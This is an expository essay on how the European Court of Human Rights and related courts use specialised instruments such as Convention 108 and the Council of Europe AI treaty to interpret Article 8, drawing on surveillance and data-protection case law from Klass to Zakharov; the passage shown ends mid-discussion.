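# How human rights courts use new AI standards to interpret old rights

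## Rights courts and the missing enforcement of AI rules

A human rights court hears complaints that a state has violated a person's rights, and its judgments bind that state. These rights tend to be old and brief. Europe's right to respect for private life dates from 1950 and is two sentences long, with no reference to computers. When judges apply it to phone tapping, a DNA database or facial recognition, they often consult newer, more detailed texts, such as a data protection treaty or official guidelines. These texts are specialised instruments, and a court is borrowing when it uses one to decide what a general right requires.

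Borrowing matters for artificial intelligence because governments have begun to agree on AI rules without giving people an international court in which to enforce them. The leading example is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the AI treaty), which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius. A person harmed by a government's algorithm cannot bring an international case under the AI treaty, but she can complain that the government violated her right to private life. The judges may then consult the AI treaty to decide what that right requires. Nobody yet knows how well this indirect route can hold states to account for systems that are opaque or do not work as intended, but half a century of cases about surveillance and personal data gives some idea.

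### The courts

The Council of Europe's European Convention on Human Rights (the Convention), formally the *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* (1950), binds 46 states. The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union and has nineteen more members. The rights in the Convention include life, liberty, a fair trial, free expression and private life.

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg (the Strasbourg Court) hears complaints under the Convention. It has one judge for each state, elected by the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly for a single nine-year term. Single judges and committees of three deal with the simpler cases. Chambers of seven take most of the others, and a Grand Chamber of seventeen hears the few that raise a serious question about what the Convention means. States can sue each other, but most cases come from individuals,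 companies and associations. The defendant is always a state, so a person with a grievance against a technology company has to argue that the state failed to protect her from it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg (the Luxembourg Court), interprets EU law for the 27 member states. EU law includes its own bill of rights, the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Individuals seldom bring cases to the court directly. Typically, a national judge who is unsure what EU law requires pauses the case, sends the court a question, and then decides the case in line with the answer. A national judge must refuse to apply a national statute that conflicts with EU law. This gives a Luxembourg ruling more direct force than a Strasbourg one, though the Charter binds member states only when they are implementing EU law.

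National courts come before both, and their powers vary. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court can void a statute that violates basic rights. British judges can declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with the Convention, but the Act stays in force until Parliament or ministers change it. The Convention leaves the main work of protecting rights to national authorities, a principle called subsidiarity. The registry of the European Court of Human Rights writes in its admissibility guide that the Court should therefore step in only where states have failed.

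### Article 8 and its three questions

Most of the cases that bear on AI so far concern Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private life, family life, the home and correspondence. The Convention contains no separate right to data protection. Article 8 protects personal data instead, as the registry of the European Court of Human Rights (2025) explains in its guide to data protection cases, but it does not cover every operation on someone's data.

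Suppose police connect cameras in a railway station to software that compares every passing face with a list of wanted people. A commuter who is not on the list challenges this in court. The judges first ask whether her complaint concerns one of the four interests in Article 8 and whether the state has interfered with it. If so, the state must justify the interference on three questions, and it loses if it fails any of them.

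The interference must also have been in accordance with the law, which requires more than the existence of a statute. According to the Council of Europe's *The European Convention on Human Rights and The European Social Charter*, a handbook on how the two treaties apply to AI, the public must be able to find the law and foresee how and when it might restrict their rights, and there must be safeguards against arbitrary use. A general power to prevent crime might therefore not cover the station cameras if no rule settles who goes on the list or how long the police keep the facial data of people who match nobody on it. Opaque software makes the test harder to meet because, even when the rules are public, no one, including the police, may be able to predict whom the system will flag.

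The court asks whether the measure pursued a legitimate aim, and governments rarely lose on this question. Article 8 permits only these aims: national security, public safety, the country's economic well-being, preventing crime and disorder, and protecting health, morals or other people's rights. Catching wanted suspects clearly qualifies.

According to the handbook, to prove that a measure was necessary in a democratic society, the state must show that it met a pressing social need, was proportionate to its aim, and was the least restrictive way to achieve it. For the station, that means asking whether the police could find the same suspects without scanning thousands of other people, how often the software picks out the wrong person, and what happens to that person when it does. The European Court of Human Rights notes in its guide to Article 8 that where officials have discretion, the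 procedural safeguards available to the individual weigh heavily in deciding whether the state went too far.

How strictly the judges press these questions depends on the margin of appreciation, the room for choice that the Strasbourg Court leaves to national authorities on the theory that they know local conditions better. The margin narrows when an important part of a person's existence or identity is at stake. It widens when European states disagree about how much an interest matters or how best to protect it. Specialised instruments carry weight in Strasbourg partly because a treaty that many governments have signed is evidence that they agree. The first state to deploy a new technology will often find no agreed standard to measure it against. But in *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom*, a 2008 judgment about police files of DNA and fingerprints, the Grand Chamber held that a state claiming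 a pioneer role in new technologies "bears special responsibility for striking the right balance".

Article 8 can also impose a positive obligation, which is a duty on the state to protect people's rights, including against private parties and dangers that the authorities could foresee. If the station's owner ran the cameras for its own purposes, the commuter could argue that the state should have regulated them. Such claims are harder to win. The judges ask how much is at stake for the applicant and whether the duty she wants to impose is, in the words of the guide to Article 8, "narrow and precise or broad and indeterminate". A detailed AI standard could help her show that the duty is narrow and precise, because she could accuse the state of leaving out a specific test or check instead of a general failure to protect her.

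### What the AI treaty leaves out

Compared with this machinery, the AI treaty has little enforcement. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each party must report to a Conference of the Parties, made up of the parties' representatives, on what it has done. The Conference may recommend how to interpret the treaty. The Council of Europe (2024) states in its explanatory report that these recommendations are not legally binding, though parties should take them into account in good faith. If two parties disagree over the treaty, they must negotiate or find another peaceful means of settlement that both accept, and no provision sends the dispute to a court.

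The AI treaty gives individuals some recourse at the national level. Article 14 requires each party to give people an effective possibility of complaining to "competent authorities", and Article 26 requires it to have an independent body to oversee compliance. Both articles leave governments considerable discretion. A party owes remedies only to the extent that its other international obligations already require them, and the explanatory report allows oversight functions inside government bodies if they are sufficiently separate from the officials they oversee. If the national authority rejects a complaint, the treaty provides no international body to which the complainant can turn.

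The drafters left this gap partly on purpose, for existing courts to fill. They did not set out to create new human rights, according to the explanatory report, and they assumed that each party already had mechanisms for deciding human rights claims. For members of the Council of Europe, the Strasbourg Court is one of those mechanisms. But it has no jurisdiction over Japan or the United States, which have also signed the AI treaty, so it cannot fill the gap for people there. The treaty is also very new. The European Union became its first party only in May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026).

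### The indirect channel

The remaining route is through general rights, and it depends on five steps. A person must learn that an authority has used AI on her, a court must accept her complaint, the judges must draw on a specialised standard, they must find a violation, and the state must then change its practice. If any step fails, the AI rule has no practical effect through this route, however well drafted it is.

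Learning that AI was used is the easiest link to overlook. The commuter can at least see the cameras, if not what the software does with her face. Someone whose benefit claim an algorithm has marked as suspicious may receive a letter that never mentions it. The AI treaty requires each party to ensure that authorities document systems that could significantly affect human rights, and that affected people have enough information to contest decisions based on them. But the duty to inform those people applies only "where appropriate and applicable", and the state initially decides when that is.

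Then a court has to take the case. The Strasbourg Court requires victim status, which means that the measure must have affected the applicant personally. She cannot challenge a law on behalf of the public. She must also have exhausted national remedies by taking her complaint through the courts at home, and must apply within four months of the final decision there. Article 13 of the Convention in turn requires the state to provide an effective remedy before a national authority, and failing to provide one can itself be a violation.

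Few applications get past these filters. In 2020 the Strasbourg Court disposed of 39,190 applications and declared inadmissible or struck out 37,289 of them, or 95%. That figure shows how often a case can end before any judge considers what a right requires. It does not measure the chances of a well-prepared complaint about AI, because the parties had settled some of those cases and many others were presumably hopeless from the start. Victim status is the filter most likely to stop AI cases, because a person who cannot find out whether a system processed her data will struggle to prove that it affected her.

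The idea depends on courts borrowing standards from elsewhere, which the Strasbourg Court has long done. Its judges treat the Convention as a living instrument, read in the light of present-day conditions, and they use specialised instruments to help establish what those conditions are. For example, the term "personal data" does not appear in the Convention, so in *Amann v. Switzerland* (2000) the judges took their definition from Convention 108, the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty: any information relating to an identified or identifiable individual. That definition is broad enough to cover things nobody had in mind in 1981. In *Benedik v. Slovenia* (2018), the Court applied Article 8 to the subscriber information behind a dynamic IP address, the temporary number an internet provider assigns to a customer's connection. Judges could use the AI treaty in the same way, to interpret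 words such as "safeguards" or "necessary". They are not obliged to, and a borrowed standard is only one of several considerations.

Borrowing an AI standard is therefore a separate step from finding a violation. Judges may cite the standard at length and still conclude that the government stayed within its margin of appreciation. They may also find a violation on a narrow ground, for instance that the statute was too vague. The government can then pass a clearer statute and keep using the same system, so the police could go on scanning the commuter's face under better rules.

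The last stage is execution, a state's compliance with the judgment. The Strasbourg Court can award the applicant money, but it cannot repeal a law or switch off a camera. Under Article 46 of the Convention, states promise to abide by judgments against them, and the Committee of Ministers, made up of representatives of the member governments, supervises whether they do. If a government refuses, the Committee can vote by a two-thirds majority to ask the Court whether the state has broken its promise. If the Court finds that it has, the case returns to the Committee, which considers what to do next. The pressure is political throughout. It can work, but AI makes compliance harder to check, because a government may amend the rules while the software behaves much as it did before.

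All five links came under strain well before any court dealt with AI. In the secret surveillance cases that began in 1978, the Strasbourg Court had to decide whether people could complain of a measure that the authorities had hidden from them. The disputes over telephone and internet records after 2014 showed what happens when governments lose and do not want to comply. The judgments on algorithms and facial recognition, from 2017 onwards, test the same links on systems that are harder to inspect. The practice of borrowing is older than any of these cases and began with treaties unrelated to technology.

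## How other treaties entered human rights judgments, 1975–2010

*Golder v. the United Kingdom* (1975) is an early example of the European Court of Human Rights borrowing from another treaty. In 1970 the British Home Secretary refused to let a prisoner named Golder consult a solicitor about suing a prison officer for libel. Article 6 of the European Convention entitles people to a fair hearing of their civil claims, but it does not mention a right to start a case. The Court had to decide whether Article 6 nevertheless contained that right.

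The judges took their method from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement with rules for interpreting treaties. The convention was not yet in force, but they considered that those rules restated principles states already accepted. Under Article 31, interpreters start from the ordinary meaning of the words, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Under Article 31(3)(c), they must also consider other international rules that are relevant and "applicable in the relations between the parties".

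The judges in Golder's case used very general rules. One was the principle that a person must be able to bring a civil claim before a judge. They also pointed to the Statute of the Council of Europe, the organisation's founding treaty, which commits every member to the rule of law. They reasoned that if Article 6 covered only cases already under way, a state could abolish its courts without violating it. They concluded that the right of access was inherent in Article 6, and denied that they were "forcing new obligations" on states.

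Other treaties can also count against an applicant. In a separate opinion, Judge Zekia cited the 1955 European Convention on Establishment to argue that when states wanted a treaty to include access to courts, they wrote it in expressly. *The use of Council of Europe treaties in the case-law* (2011), a survey by the European Court of Human Rights' research staff, includes his opinion.

### The living instrument and its limits

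Three years later the judges considered other states' practices as well as the treaties they had signed. In *Tyrer v. the United Kingdom* (1978), a juvenile court on the Isle of Man had sentenced a 15-year-old boy to three strokes of the birch. The island's parliament had voted 31 to 1 to keep the punishment for violent crimes, and 31,000 of roughly 45,000 voters had reportedly signed a petition for it. The judges nevertheless found a violation of Article 3, which prohibits inhuman and degrading punishment. They called the Convention "a living instrument" and said they were bound to be influenced by the commonly accepted standards in member states' penal policy.

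The doctrine has limits, because a new specialised treaty can be evidence that an old right covers its subject or evidence that states wanted to deal with the subject separately. In *Soering v. the United Kingdom* (1989), the European Court of Human Rights quoted that passage from *Tyrer* but rejected Amnesty International's argument that the death penalty had itself become inhuman by Western European standards. States had recently drawn up an optional protocol abolishing the death penalty in peacetime, which suggested to the judges that states meant to change the rule by amendment, each at its own pace. Yet the Court also held that the UN Convention against Torture's express ban on extraditing people to face torture did not prevent Article 3 from already containing a similar ban.

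*Marckx v. Belgium* (1979) went further than *Tyrer* because the judges relied on treaties that few states had ratified. Under Belgian law, an unmarried woman did not become her child's legal mother simply by giving birth. The judges cited two conventions, from 1962 and 1975, that supported automatic recognition, although Belgium had ratified neither. The Court gave less weight to the small number of ratifications than to the direction in which the domestic law of the great majority of member states was moving.

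*Glass v. the United Kingdom* (2004) is a modest example of judges using another treaty. Doctors had given a severely disabled boy a powerful painkiller against his mother's wishes. The judges took account of the Oviedo Convention, the Council of Europe's 1997 treaty on biomedicine, although not every member state had ratified it. They found British rules on consent consistent with that treaty, but the government lost because the hospital had not asked a court to settle the disagreement with the mother. In cases against Turkey around the same time, the judges also used environmental treaties that Turkey had not signed.

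### The rule in Demir and Baykara

The Strasbourg Court first explained this practice at length in *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008). In 1993 a union of municipal civil servants signed a two-year collective agreement with the council of Gaziantep, a city in southern Turkey. The council failed to pay what it had promised, and the union sued. A local court ruled for the union, using conventions of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, to fill a gap in Turkish legislation. Turkey's Court of Cassation reversed that decision, holding that the union had never legally existed. After an audit, the union's members had to repay the extra income they had received.

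Before the Grand Chamber, Turkey objected to the use of treaties it had not accepted. It had joined the European Social Charter, the Council of Europe's treaty on social and economic rights, but had not accepted the articles on the rights to organise and to bargain collectively. Turkey argued that reading those rights into Article 11 of the Convention, which protects freedom of association, would indirectly bind it to those articles. It accepted that other treaties could help to interpret the Convention, but only if they bound the state in question.

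The Grand Chamber rejected this limit. It held that the Court "can and must" consider other international law, how competent bodies interpret that law, and the practice of European states when defining the Convention's terms. The state in the case need not have ratified every relevant instrument. It is enough that the instruments show a continuous evolution in international law, or in the domestic law of most member states, and "in a precise area, that there is common ground in modern societies".

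The words "in a precise area" limit how much a vague instrument can contribute. In a case about facial recognition, agreement that police must measure the technology's error rate before using it would help a judge far more than agreement that governments should use AI responsibly.

The rule in *Demir and Baykara* is looser than Article 31(3)(c), which covers only rules "applicable in the relations between the parties". On the strictest reading, "the parties" means every party to the treaty that the court is interpreting. A World Trade Organization panel took roughly that view in 2006, when it declined to apply treaties that did not bind all of the organisation's members. Turkey argued for a middle position, under which the instrument must bind the state in the case. The Grand Chamber's rule does not require the instrument to bind either all the parties or the state in the case. On the strictest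 reading, judges could not use the AI treaty under Article 31(3)(c) until all 46 member states had joined it. Under the Grand Chamber's rule, they could use it much sooner if they found common ground among states.

Systemic integration means reading a treaty in harmony with the rest of international law. *Fragmentation of International Law Revisited* (2015), an article on the Strasbourg case law, concludes that the Court has developed its own principle for doing this, distinct from the Vienna Convention's. According to Staes, in *When the European Court of Human Rights refers to External Instruments*, a summary of her doctoral research, the Court still cites Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention, but it tends to do so when another international obligation threatens to conflict with the European Convention, and almost never does so to bring in higher standards from other human rights treaties.

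Turkey might well have lost even under the rule it proposed. It had ratified the main ILO convention on the right to form unions in 1993, and its constitution made that convention directly applicable in Turkish courts. It had also ratified two ILO conventions on collective bargaining, one of them in 1952. The judges also cited the Charter article that Turkey had declined to accept, and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which was not then binding and could not have bound Turkey anyway. They noted that the vast majority of European states let civil servants bargain collectively. On this evidence they abandoned the Court's case law from the 1970s, which had held that Article 11 contained no right to collective bargaining. The judges clearly stated that ratification is unnecessary, but because Turkey had ratified several of the relevant treaties, the case is a weak test of what happens when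 a state has accepted none of them.

### Convention 108 as the closest precedent

Convention 108 resembles the AI treaty more than any of these instruments do. Both are Council of Europe treaties about a technology, and both require governments to adopt national rules but give individuals no international court. *Data Protection in Private Relations and the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024) describes Convention 108 as having no rules on its own enforcement, although judges must take it into account when they interpret Article 8. The convention built on existing national laws. The German state of Hesse passed the world's first data protection law in 1970, and Sweden, France and West Germany followed within the decade.

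The Strasbourg judges cited Convention 108 in *Z v. Finland* (1997), sixteen years after it opened for signature. Police were investigating a man for knowingly exposing women to HIV. They seized his wife's medical records and had her doctors testify, and an appeal court later revealed her identity and her infection in its judgment. The Strasbourg judges relied on Convention 108 to support their holding that national law must contain safeguards against improper disclosure of health data. But they also cited its Article 9, which allows exceptions for the prosecution of crime, and accepted the seizure and the doctors' testimony. Finland lost over the publication of her identity and a plan to open the court file to the public after ten years. Convention 108 supported both the duty to protect health data and the exception to it, and the judges decided the case by weighing her interests themselves.

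In two cases from 2000, the Court used Convention 108 to help decide that government records fell within Article 8, which protects private life. Swiss authorities had kept an index card on Mr Amann, a businessman, after intercepting a call to him from the Soviet embassy. Romania's intelligence service held a file on Mr Rotaru that wrongly linked him to a far-right movement in his youth. The governments disputed that these records concerned private life. The Court rejected this argument by citing the broad definition of personal data in Convention 108, even though Romania did not ratify that treaty until 2002. Both governments lost because their laws did not say clearly enough when officials could create and keep such records. The Court took that requirement from its earlier surveillance cases, not from Convention 108.

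Data protection standards had much more influence on the judgment in *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008). Police in Sheffield had taken fingerprints and DNA from S., an 11-year-old charged with attempted robbery, and from Michael Marper, charged with harassing his partner. A court acquitted S., and prosecutors dropped the case against Marper. The police refused to destroy the material because a 2001 statute allowed them to keep it indefinitely.

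The government had strong evidence that the database was useful. By September 2005 the database held about 181,000 DNA profiles that the police would have had to destroy under the old law. Of these, 8,251 had matched crime-scene traces from 13,079 offences, including 109 murders. The judges called the figures impressive but noted that they did not show how many matches had led to convictions, or how many had depended on keeping everyone's DNA forever. They accepted that the larger database had helped to detect and prevent crime, then considered whether keeping the data of unconvicted people was proportionate.

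The most relevant rule in Convention 108 was Article 5, which requires that stored data not be excessive and that authorities keep them in identifiable form no longer than the purpose of storing them requires. The convention's list of especially sensitive data was also relevant, because it includes data that reveal racial origin, and police could infer a person's likely ethnic origin from a DNA profile. The convention's definition of personal data covered all three kinds of material, but this mattered less because the government had already accepted that they were personal data under its own data protection law.

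Article 5 alone could not settle the dispute, because the government's purpose was to solve future crimes, and a profile might serve that purpose for as long as its owner lived. The judges found more specific guidance in two non-binding recommendations by the Committee of Ministers. The 1987 recommendation on police files lists acquittal and the person's age among the factors to consider when deciding whether to delete data. The 1992 recommendation on DNA provides that authorities should not normally keep samples after the final decision in a case. It allows them to keep the results of the analysis if a court has convicted someone of a serious offence against the person, but only for strictly defined periods.

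National practice supported the same conclusion. The United Kingdom was the only member state that expressly allowed the systematic and indefinite retention of DNA from people who had not been convicted. Within the United Kingdom, Scotland kept such DNA only from adults suspected of violent or sexual offences, and only for three years unless a judge extended the period. The government argued that the United Kingdom led Europe in the use of DNA, so comparisons with less advanced countries meant little. The judges instead gave considerable weight to the "strong consensus" among the other states and held that it narrowed the margin of appreciation.

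The judges then found unanimously that the "blanket and indiscriminate" power violated Article 8. The police could keep the data however minor the offence and however young the suspect, with no time limit and no independent review of whether keeping it was justified. These defects closely match the matters that governments were supposed to regulate under the recommendations. The judges did not decide whether the statute was precise enough, so the government could not comply merely by writing the same power more clearly. The Council of Europe's *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* reports that police later destroyed DNA records of innocent people.

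Privacy International, a campaign group, had also intervened in the case to argue that the Council of Europe's data protection principles should guide the proportionality test. Future applicants could use the AI treaty in the same way, but its standards may be harder to apply, because judging whether software is reliable enough is much harder than checking whether a statute contains a time limit.

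### Citing an instrument and relying on it

A judgment can cite a treaty that had no effect on the result. Strasbourg judgments usually have a section listing relevant international materials, and the judges may never return to them. The Court's 2011 survey found references to 56 Council of Europe treaties up to June of that year, most often to the European Social Charter. But the survey included passing mentions and references in dissenting opinions and the parties' arguments. It lists several prison cases under the Statute of the Council of Europe, for example, only because the judges quoted a recommendation that mentions the Statute. In *Golder*, however, the judges used the Statute to establish a right. According to the survey, the Court had relied on most of the 56 treaties or at least described them as relevant law, but this finding does not separate the two uses.

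Glas (2017), in *The European Court of Human Rights' Use of Non-Binding ... Documents*, used this distinction in a study of 795 judgments. She recorded which documents the Court cited, where they appeared in its reasoning, what purpose they served, and whether the judges followed them. She reports that the Court lists international materials in many judgments but uses them in only some of those to decide whether there was a violation.

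Judges have reasons to cite outside sources sparingly. Voeten, in *Why Cite External Legal Sources?* (2022), argues that such a source can make a ruling more persuasive but can also raise the suspicion that the judges are deferring to someone other than the states that created their court. If so, they should prefer uncontroversial sources and be most careful when they rule against a government. His data broadly fit this prediction. Among judgments with some new legal interpretation, 15% mentioned external international law, and most of those references were to Council of Europe documents or institutions. The Court cited rulings of other international courts in only 3% of its judgments, and even less often when it found a violation.

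Staes studied all 136 Grand Chamber judgments from *Demir and Baykara* to the end of 2015 and found that about 70% cited an external instrument in their legal reasoning, with no clear trend over time. Her figure is much higher than Voeten's 15%, probably because the two counted different cases, since the Grand Chamber hears the most difficult ones. Staes also found that judges sometimes cited an instrument only to reject it, and the rejected instrument usually set a higher standard of protection than the Court applied.

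Citing another treaty body's decision may have little effect on a judgment, as in *Correia de Matos v. Portugal* (2018). Portugal did not allow defendants to represent themselves in criminal cases. The UN Human Rights Committee had already found that this violated the same applicant's rights under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The European Court of Human Rights discussed that decision but reached the opposite result, although the European Convention on Human Rights is almost identical to the Covenant on this point. Durmuş (2025), in *How 'Relevant' are UN Treaty Body Views for the European Court ...?*, writes that it is often unclear whether such references are more than "window dressing".

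None of these studies can fully measure a treaty's influence. Judges deliberate in secret and may cite a treaty to support a conclusion they had already reached. The reasoning in *S. and Marper* is stronger evidence than a count of citations, because the judges said that the consensus had narrowed the state's margin of appreciation and then identified the missing safeguards.

### Did states agree to this?

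Turkey's objection in *Demir and Baykara* remains the most serious. A government that ratifies a treaty but declines two of its articles has made a deliberate choice, and judges undo that choice if they find the same duties in another treaty. Staes reports a related criticism, that the Court is "cherry-picking" instruments that suit the result it wants. *Demir and Baykara* gives this criticism some support. Turkey pointed out that member states had not backed a proposal to add social rights to the Convention. The judges replied that the same states wanted to strengthen the European Social Charter, and treated this as evidence of a consensus in favour of social rights. In *Soering*, however, the Court had treated the states' preference for an optional protocol as a reason against reading a new duty into the Convention.

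In *What Is Law for the European Court of Human Rights?*, Dzehtsiarou (2018) proposes ranking the sources the Court uses. Internal sources come from within the Strasbourg system: the Court's own case law, the law and practice of the member states, and Council of Europe documents. External sources include other treaties, the reports of international organisations and the law of countries outside the Council. EU law falls between the two. He would let judges use both kinds and sees no difficulty where they agree. Where they conflict, he would give priority to internal sources, above all the law and practice of the member states, because governments complain that the Court is remote and lacks democratic input.

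Under this scheme, Convention 108 and the AI treaty are internal sources because they come from the Council of Europe, while AI principles from the United Nations would be external. But a document's origin does not show how many governments follow it. Citing a Council of Europe recommendation that most states ignore would do little to answer the complaint that judges impose duties nobody accepted.

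The disagreement became explicit in *Magyar Helsinki Bizottság v. Hungary* (2016). A Hungarian human rights organisation had asked police departments for the names of the public defenders they appointed, and two refused. Article 10 of the Convention protects the freedom to "receive and impart" information. The UN Covenant also protects the freedom to "seek" it, a word from an early draft of Article 10 that was left out of the final version. The majority nonetheless held that Article 10 can include a right of access to information held by the state, relying on the laws of most member states and on the Covenant, which every member state has ratified.

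Judge Spano, joined by Judge Kjølbro, dissented, arguing that neither the wording of Article 10 nor its drafting history supported such a right. They said the Court could not add the right to the Convention just because many countries had passed laws on access to information. Judge Sicilianos, joined by Judge Raimondi, agreed with the majority and defended its method under the Vienna Convention, which treats drafting records as only a supplementary aid to interpretation. Both sides accepted that judges may look at other treaties, but they disagreed about how far judges may rely on them to go beyond the European Convention's own words.

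One reply to the consent objection is that states agreed to the Convention's broad terms and gave the Court authority to interpret them. The Court does not enforce the other treaty, but uses it only as evidence of what those terms now mean. This answers the formal objection better than the practical one, because Turkey had to respect collective bargaining whether the judges found that duty in the Charter or in Article 11 of the Convention.

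Staes offers a narrower defence. Article 53 of the Convention prevents states from using it to reduce rights that they guarantee in national law or in other treaties. In her view, that article and Article 31(3)(c) together justify bringing a higher standard from another treaty into the Convention, provided that every member state has ratified that treaty. Her argument covers the UN Covenant and the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. It would now cover Convention 108, which all 46 states have ratified, but it would not have done so in 2000, when the judges used that treaty against Romania. It does not yet cover the AI treaty, and it does not support the Grand Chamber's broader claim about treaties that states have not ratified.

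Her figures also suggest that the objection applies to fewer cases than the debate implies. She found that the Court very rarely expands a right explicitly on the basis of non-binding instruments. Even expansions based on a mix of binding and non-binding texts had disappeared from the latest judgments she studied. This should reassure governments, but it also means that a new AI standard is more likely to help applicants define a term or narrow a state's margin, as in *S. and Marper*, than to win them a new right.

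## Secret surveillance and people who cannot prove they were watched, 1978–2016

None of this helps an applicant if the Strasbourg Court refuses to hear the complaint for lack of victim status. People who suspect the police of secretly tapping their phones face the same problem of proof as people scored by an unseen algorithm. Since the 1970s the Court has dealt with this problem in surveillance cases by letting people challenge the law itself.

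### A complaint without proof

Five German lawyers, including a judge and a senior prosecutor, brought the first case. A 1968 statute, the G 10, allowed the authorities to open mail and listen to telephone calls to protect the state's security and democratic order. The five accepted that the state needed such powers, but objected that the authorities did not always have to tell people afterwards that they had been watched, and that nobody could challenge a surveillance order in the ordinary courts. The lawyers did not know whether they had been watched themselves, and the government's representative said at the hearing that they never had been.

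In *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights heard the complaint even though the government said it had not monitored the applicants. The judges reasoned that if secrecy could keep surveillance out of court, Article 8 "could to a large extent be reduced to a nullity". They held that a person may, under certain conditions, claim to be the victim of the mere existence of secret measures or of a law permitting them. Germany's surveillance law, the G 10, exposed everyone who used the post or telephone to possible monitoring, and that threat restricted free communication whether or not anyone was listening. Part of this reasoning came from Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which had let the same applicants challenge the statute directly in 1970 because they could not know of any order made under it.

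The five applicants then lost their case. Under the G 10, officials needed factual grounds for suspecting someone of certain serious crimes, and could use surveillance only if other methods were hopeless or considerably more difficult. The head of a security agency had to apply in writing, normally to a minister. Orders lasted up to three months and could be renewed. An official qualified to be a judge screened the material and destroyed whatever was irrelevant. A board of five members of parliament, including some from the opposition, received regular reports, and an independent three-member commission could stop surveillance that it found illegal or unnecessary. The Strasbourg judges thought supervision by a judge was desirable in principle, but they accepted the board and commission as a substitute. They also allowed the authorities to withhold notice from the people watched for as long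 as telling them would defeat the purpose of the surveillance.

The judges said that, without evidence to the contrary, they had to assume the German authorities were applying the law properly. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their reasoning. Because the surveillance was secret, they had excused the applicants from proving that anyone had watched them, but that secrecy also made it very difficult for the applicants to find evidence against the assumption.

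### Clear rules and six safeguards

In *Malone v. the United Kingdom* (1984), the Strasbourg Court found violations over both phone tapping and the supply to police of lists of the numbers called, according to *Case law on the data retention of electronic communications*, a survey by Ravarani, a former vice-president of the Court. The judgment is the main source of the rule that unclear law cannot justify secret surveillance. People need not be able to predict when their own phones will be tapped, since suspects could then avoid it. But the law must set out in what circumstances and on what conditions the authorities may tap phones, and how much discretion officials have.

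This rule is easier to apply to officials' powers than to software. A government could argue that a statute satisfies *Malone* if it specifies who may run a program, on whose data and for what purpose, even if the program's results are unpredictable.

The Court worked out the necessary content of the rules in later cases, beginning with *Huvig v. France* (1990). Lawyers call the result the Weber safeguards, after *Weber and Saravia v. Germany* (2006). The law must set out at least:

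1. The nature of the offences that can justify interception, so that police cannot tap phones over trivial matters.
2. The categories of people whose communications the authorities may intercept. Otherwise officials could choose anyone.
3. A time limit, which stops surveillance from continuing by default after the reason for it has gone.
4. The procedure for examining, using and storing the data. This restricts browsing by curious officials and use for unrelated purposes.
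5. The precautions for passing data to others, who might otherwise escape the restrictions on the agency that collected them.
6. The circumstances in which officials may or must erase recordings, so that a temporary measure does not produce a permanent file.

*Weber* concerned an amended version of the G 10 that allowed strategic monitoring, in which the intelligence service searched international communications for catchwords instead of following a known suspect. According to the European Court of Human Rights' factsheet *Mass surveillance*, the judges dismissed the complaint as manifestly ill-founded, considering the German guarantees adequate and allowing the state a fairly wide margin of appreciation. A list that grew out of ordinary phone tapping thus became the test for a system that searched many people's communications. The Court kept that test for such systems until 2021, when it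 adopted eight criteria for bulk interception.

### Who may complain

After *Klass*, the case law on victim status split. Applicants who challenged a surveillance law in general could rely on its mere existence. Those who alleged that the authorities had intercepted their communications often faced the harder test of showing a "reasonable likelihood" that this had happened, particularly before the European Commission of Human Rights, which screened applications until the late 1990s.

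In *Kennedy v. the United Kingdom* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights repeated the principle from *Klass* but added two considerations: the remedies available in the applicant's country and the risk that the authorities had used secret measures against the applicant. Mr Kennedy suspected interception and complained that local calls were not reaching him and that hoax callers were wasting his time. The judges accepted him as a victim but found no violation. British law did not require the authorities to notify people, but anyone who suspected interception could complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a special court, without such notice. The law also did not permit indiscriminate capture of vast amounts of communications. Woods (2015), in *Zakharov v Russia, Grand Chamber re-affirms case law on state surveillance*, read *Kennedy* as suggesting that such capture should not be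 allowed. After Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance in 2013, she wrote, the question was whether the Court would take a hard line.

The Grand Chamber settled the test for victim status in a Russian case. Roman Zakharov edited an aviation magazine in St Petersburg and chaired the local branch of an organisation that defended press freedom. In 2003 he sued three mobile phone companies. Under ministerial Order no. 70, the companies had installed equipment that gave the Federal Security Service (FSB) direct access to their customers' calls. The Russian courts dismissed his claim because he could not prove that anyone had intercepted his calls.

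In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights said it would first examine whether the law could affect the applicant, either because she belongs to a group it targets or because it allows the interception of anyone's communications. It would then consider whether people who suspect surveillance have an effective national remedy. If they do not, the applicant need not show any risk that the authorities put her under surveillance. If they do, she must show that her personal situation puts her potentially at risk.

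Remedies matter this much because the exception is meant to stop secrecy from putting surveillance beyond the reach of every court. A national tribunal that can investigate a suspicion already provides some scrutiny. Without one, the public has reason to suspect abuse, and people may speak less freely even if the actual risk of being watched is low.

In Zakharov's case, Russian law did not require the authorities to notify people of interception at any point, yet anyone who wanted to sue had to prove the interception. The judges concluded that a person who merely suspected surveillance had no effective remedy. This finding allowed Zakharov to claim to be a victim, defeated the government's objection that he had not exhausted domestic remedies, and contributed to the finding that Russia had violated Article 8.

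Someone who suspects that police have secretly used an algorithm to flag her could use the same test if the judges treat the analysis as secret surveillance. Much would then depend on whether the national complaints body could examine the software. In a case about security files, the Court ruled that an independent authority is not an effective remedy if it lacks the expertise to evaluate the data. That ruling should help an applicant whose only recourse is to officials who cannot test the software.

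### Evidence of how a system works

Russian law satisfied several of the Weber safeguards. It described the offences clearly enough, although the judges noted with concern that they included pickpocketing. It limited each authorisation to six months and set clear rules for storing and sharing the material. But it was too vague in allowing officials to intercept communications over threats to "economic or ecological security", which no law defined. It also required them to keep plainly irrelevant recordings for six months.

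The most serious defects were outside the six safeguards. Russian law required a court's permission for interception, but the FSB and police did not have to show that permission to the phone company, because the equipment gave them direct access. Order no. 70 also barred the equipment from logging interceptions, so supervisors had no way to discover unauthorised ones.

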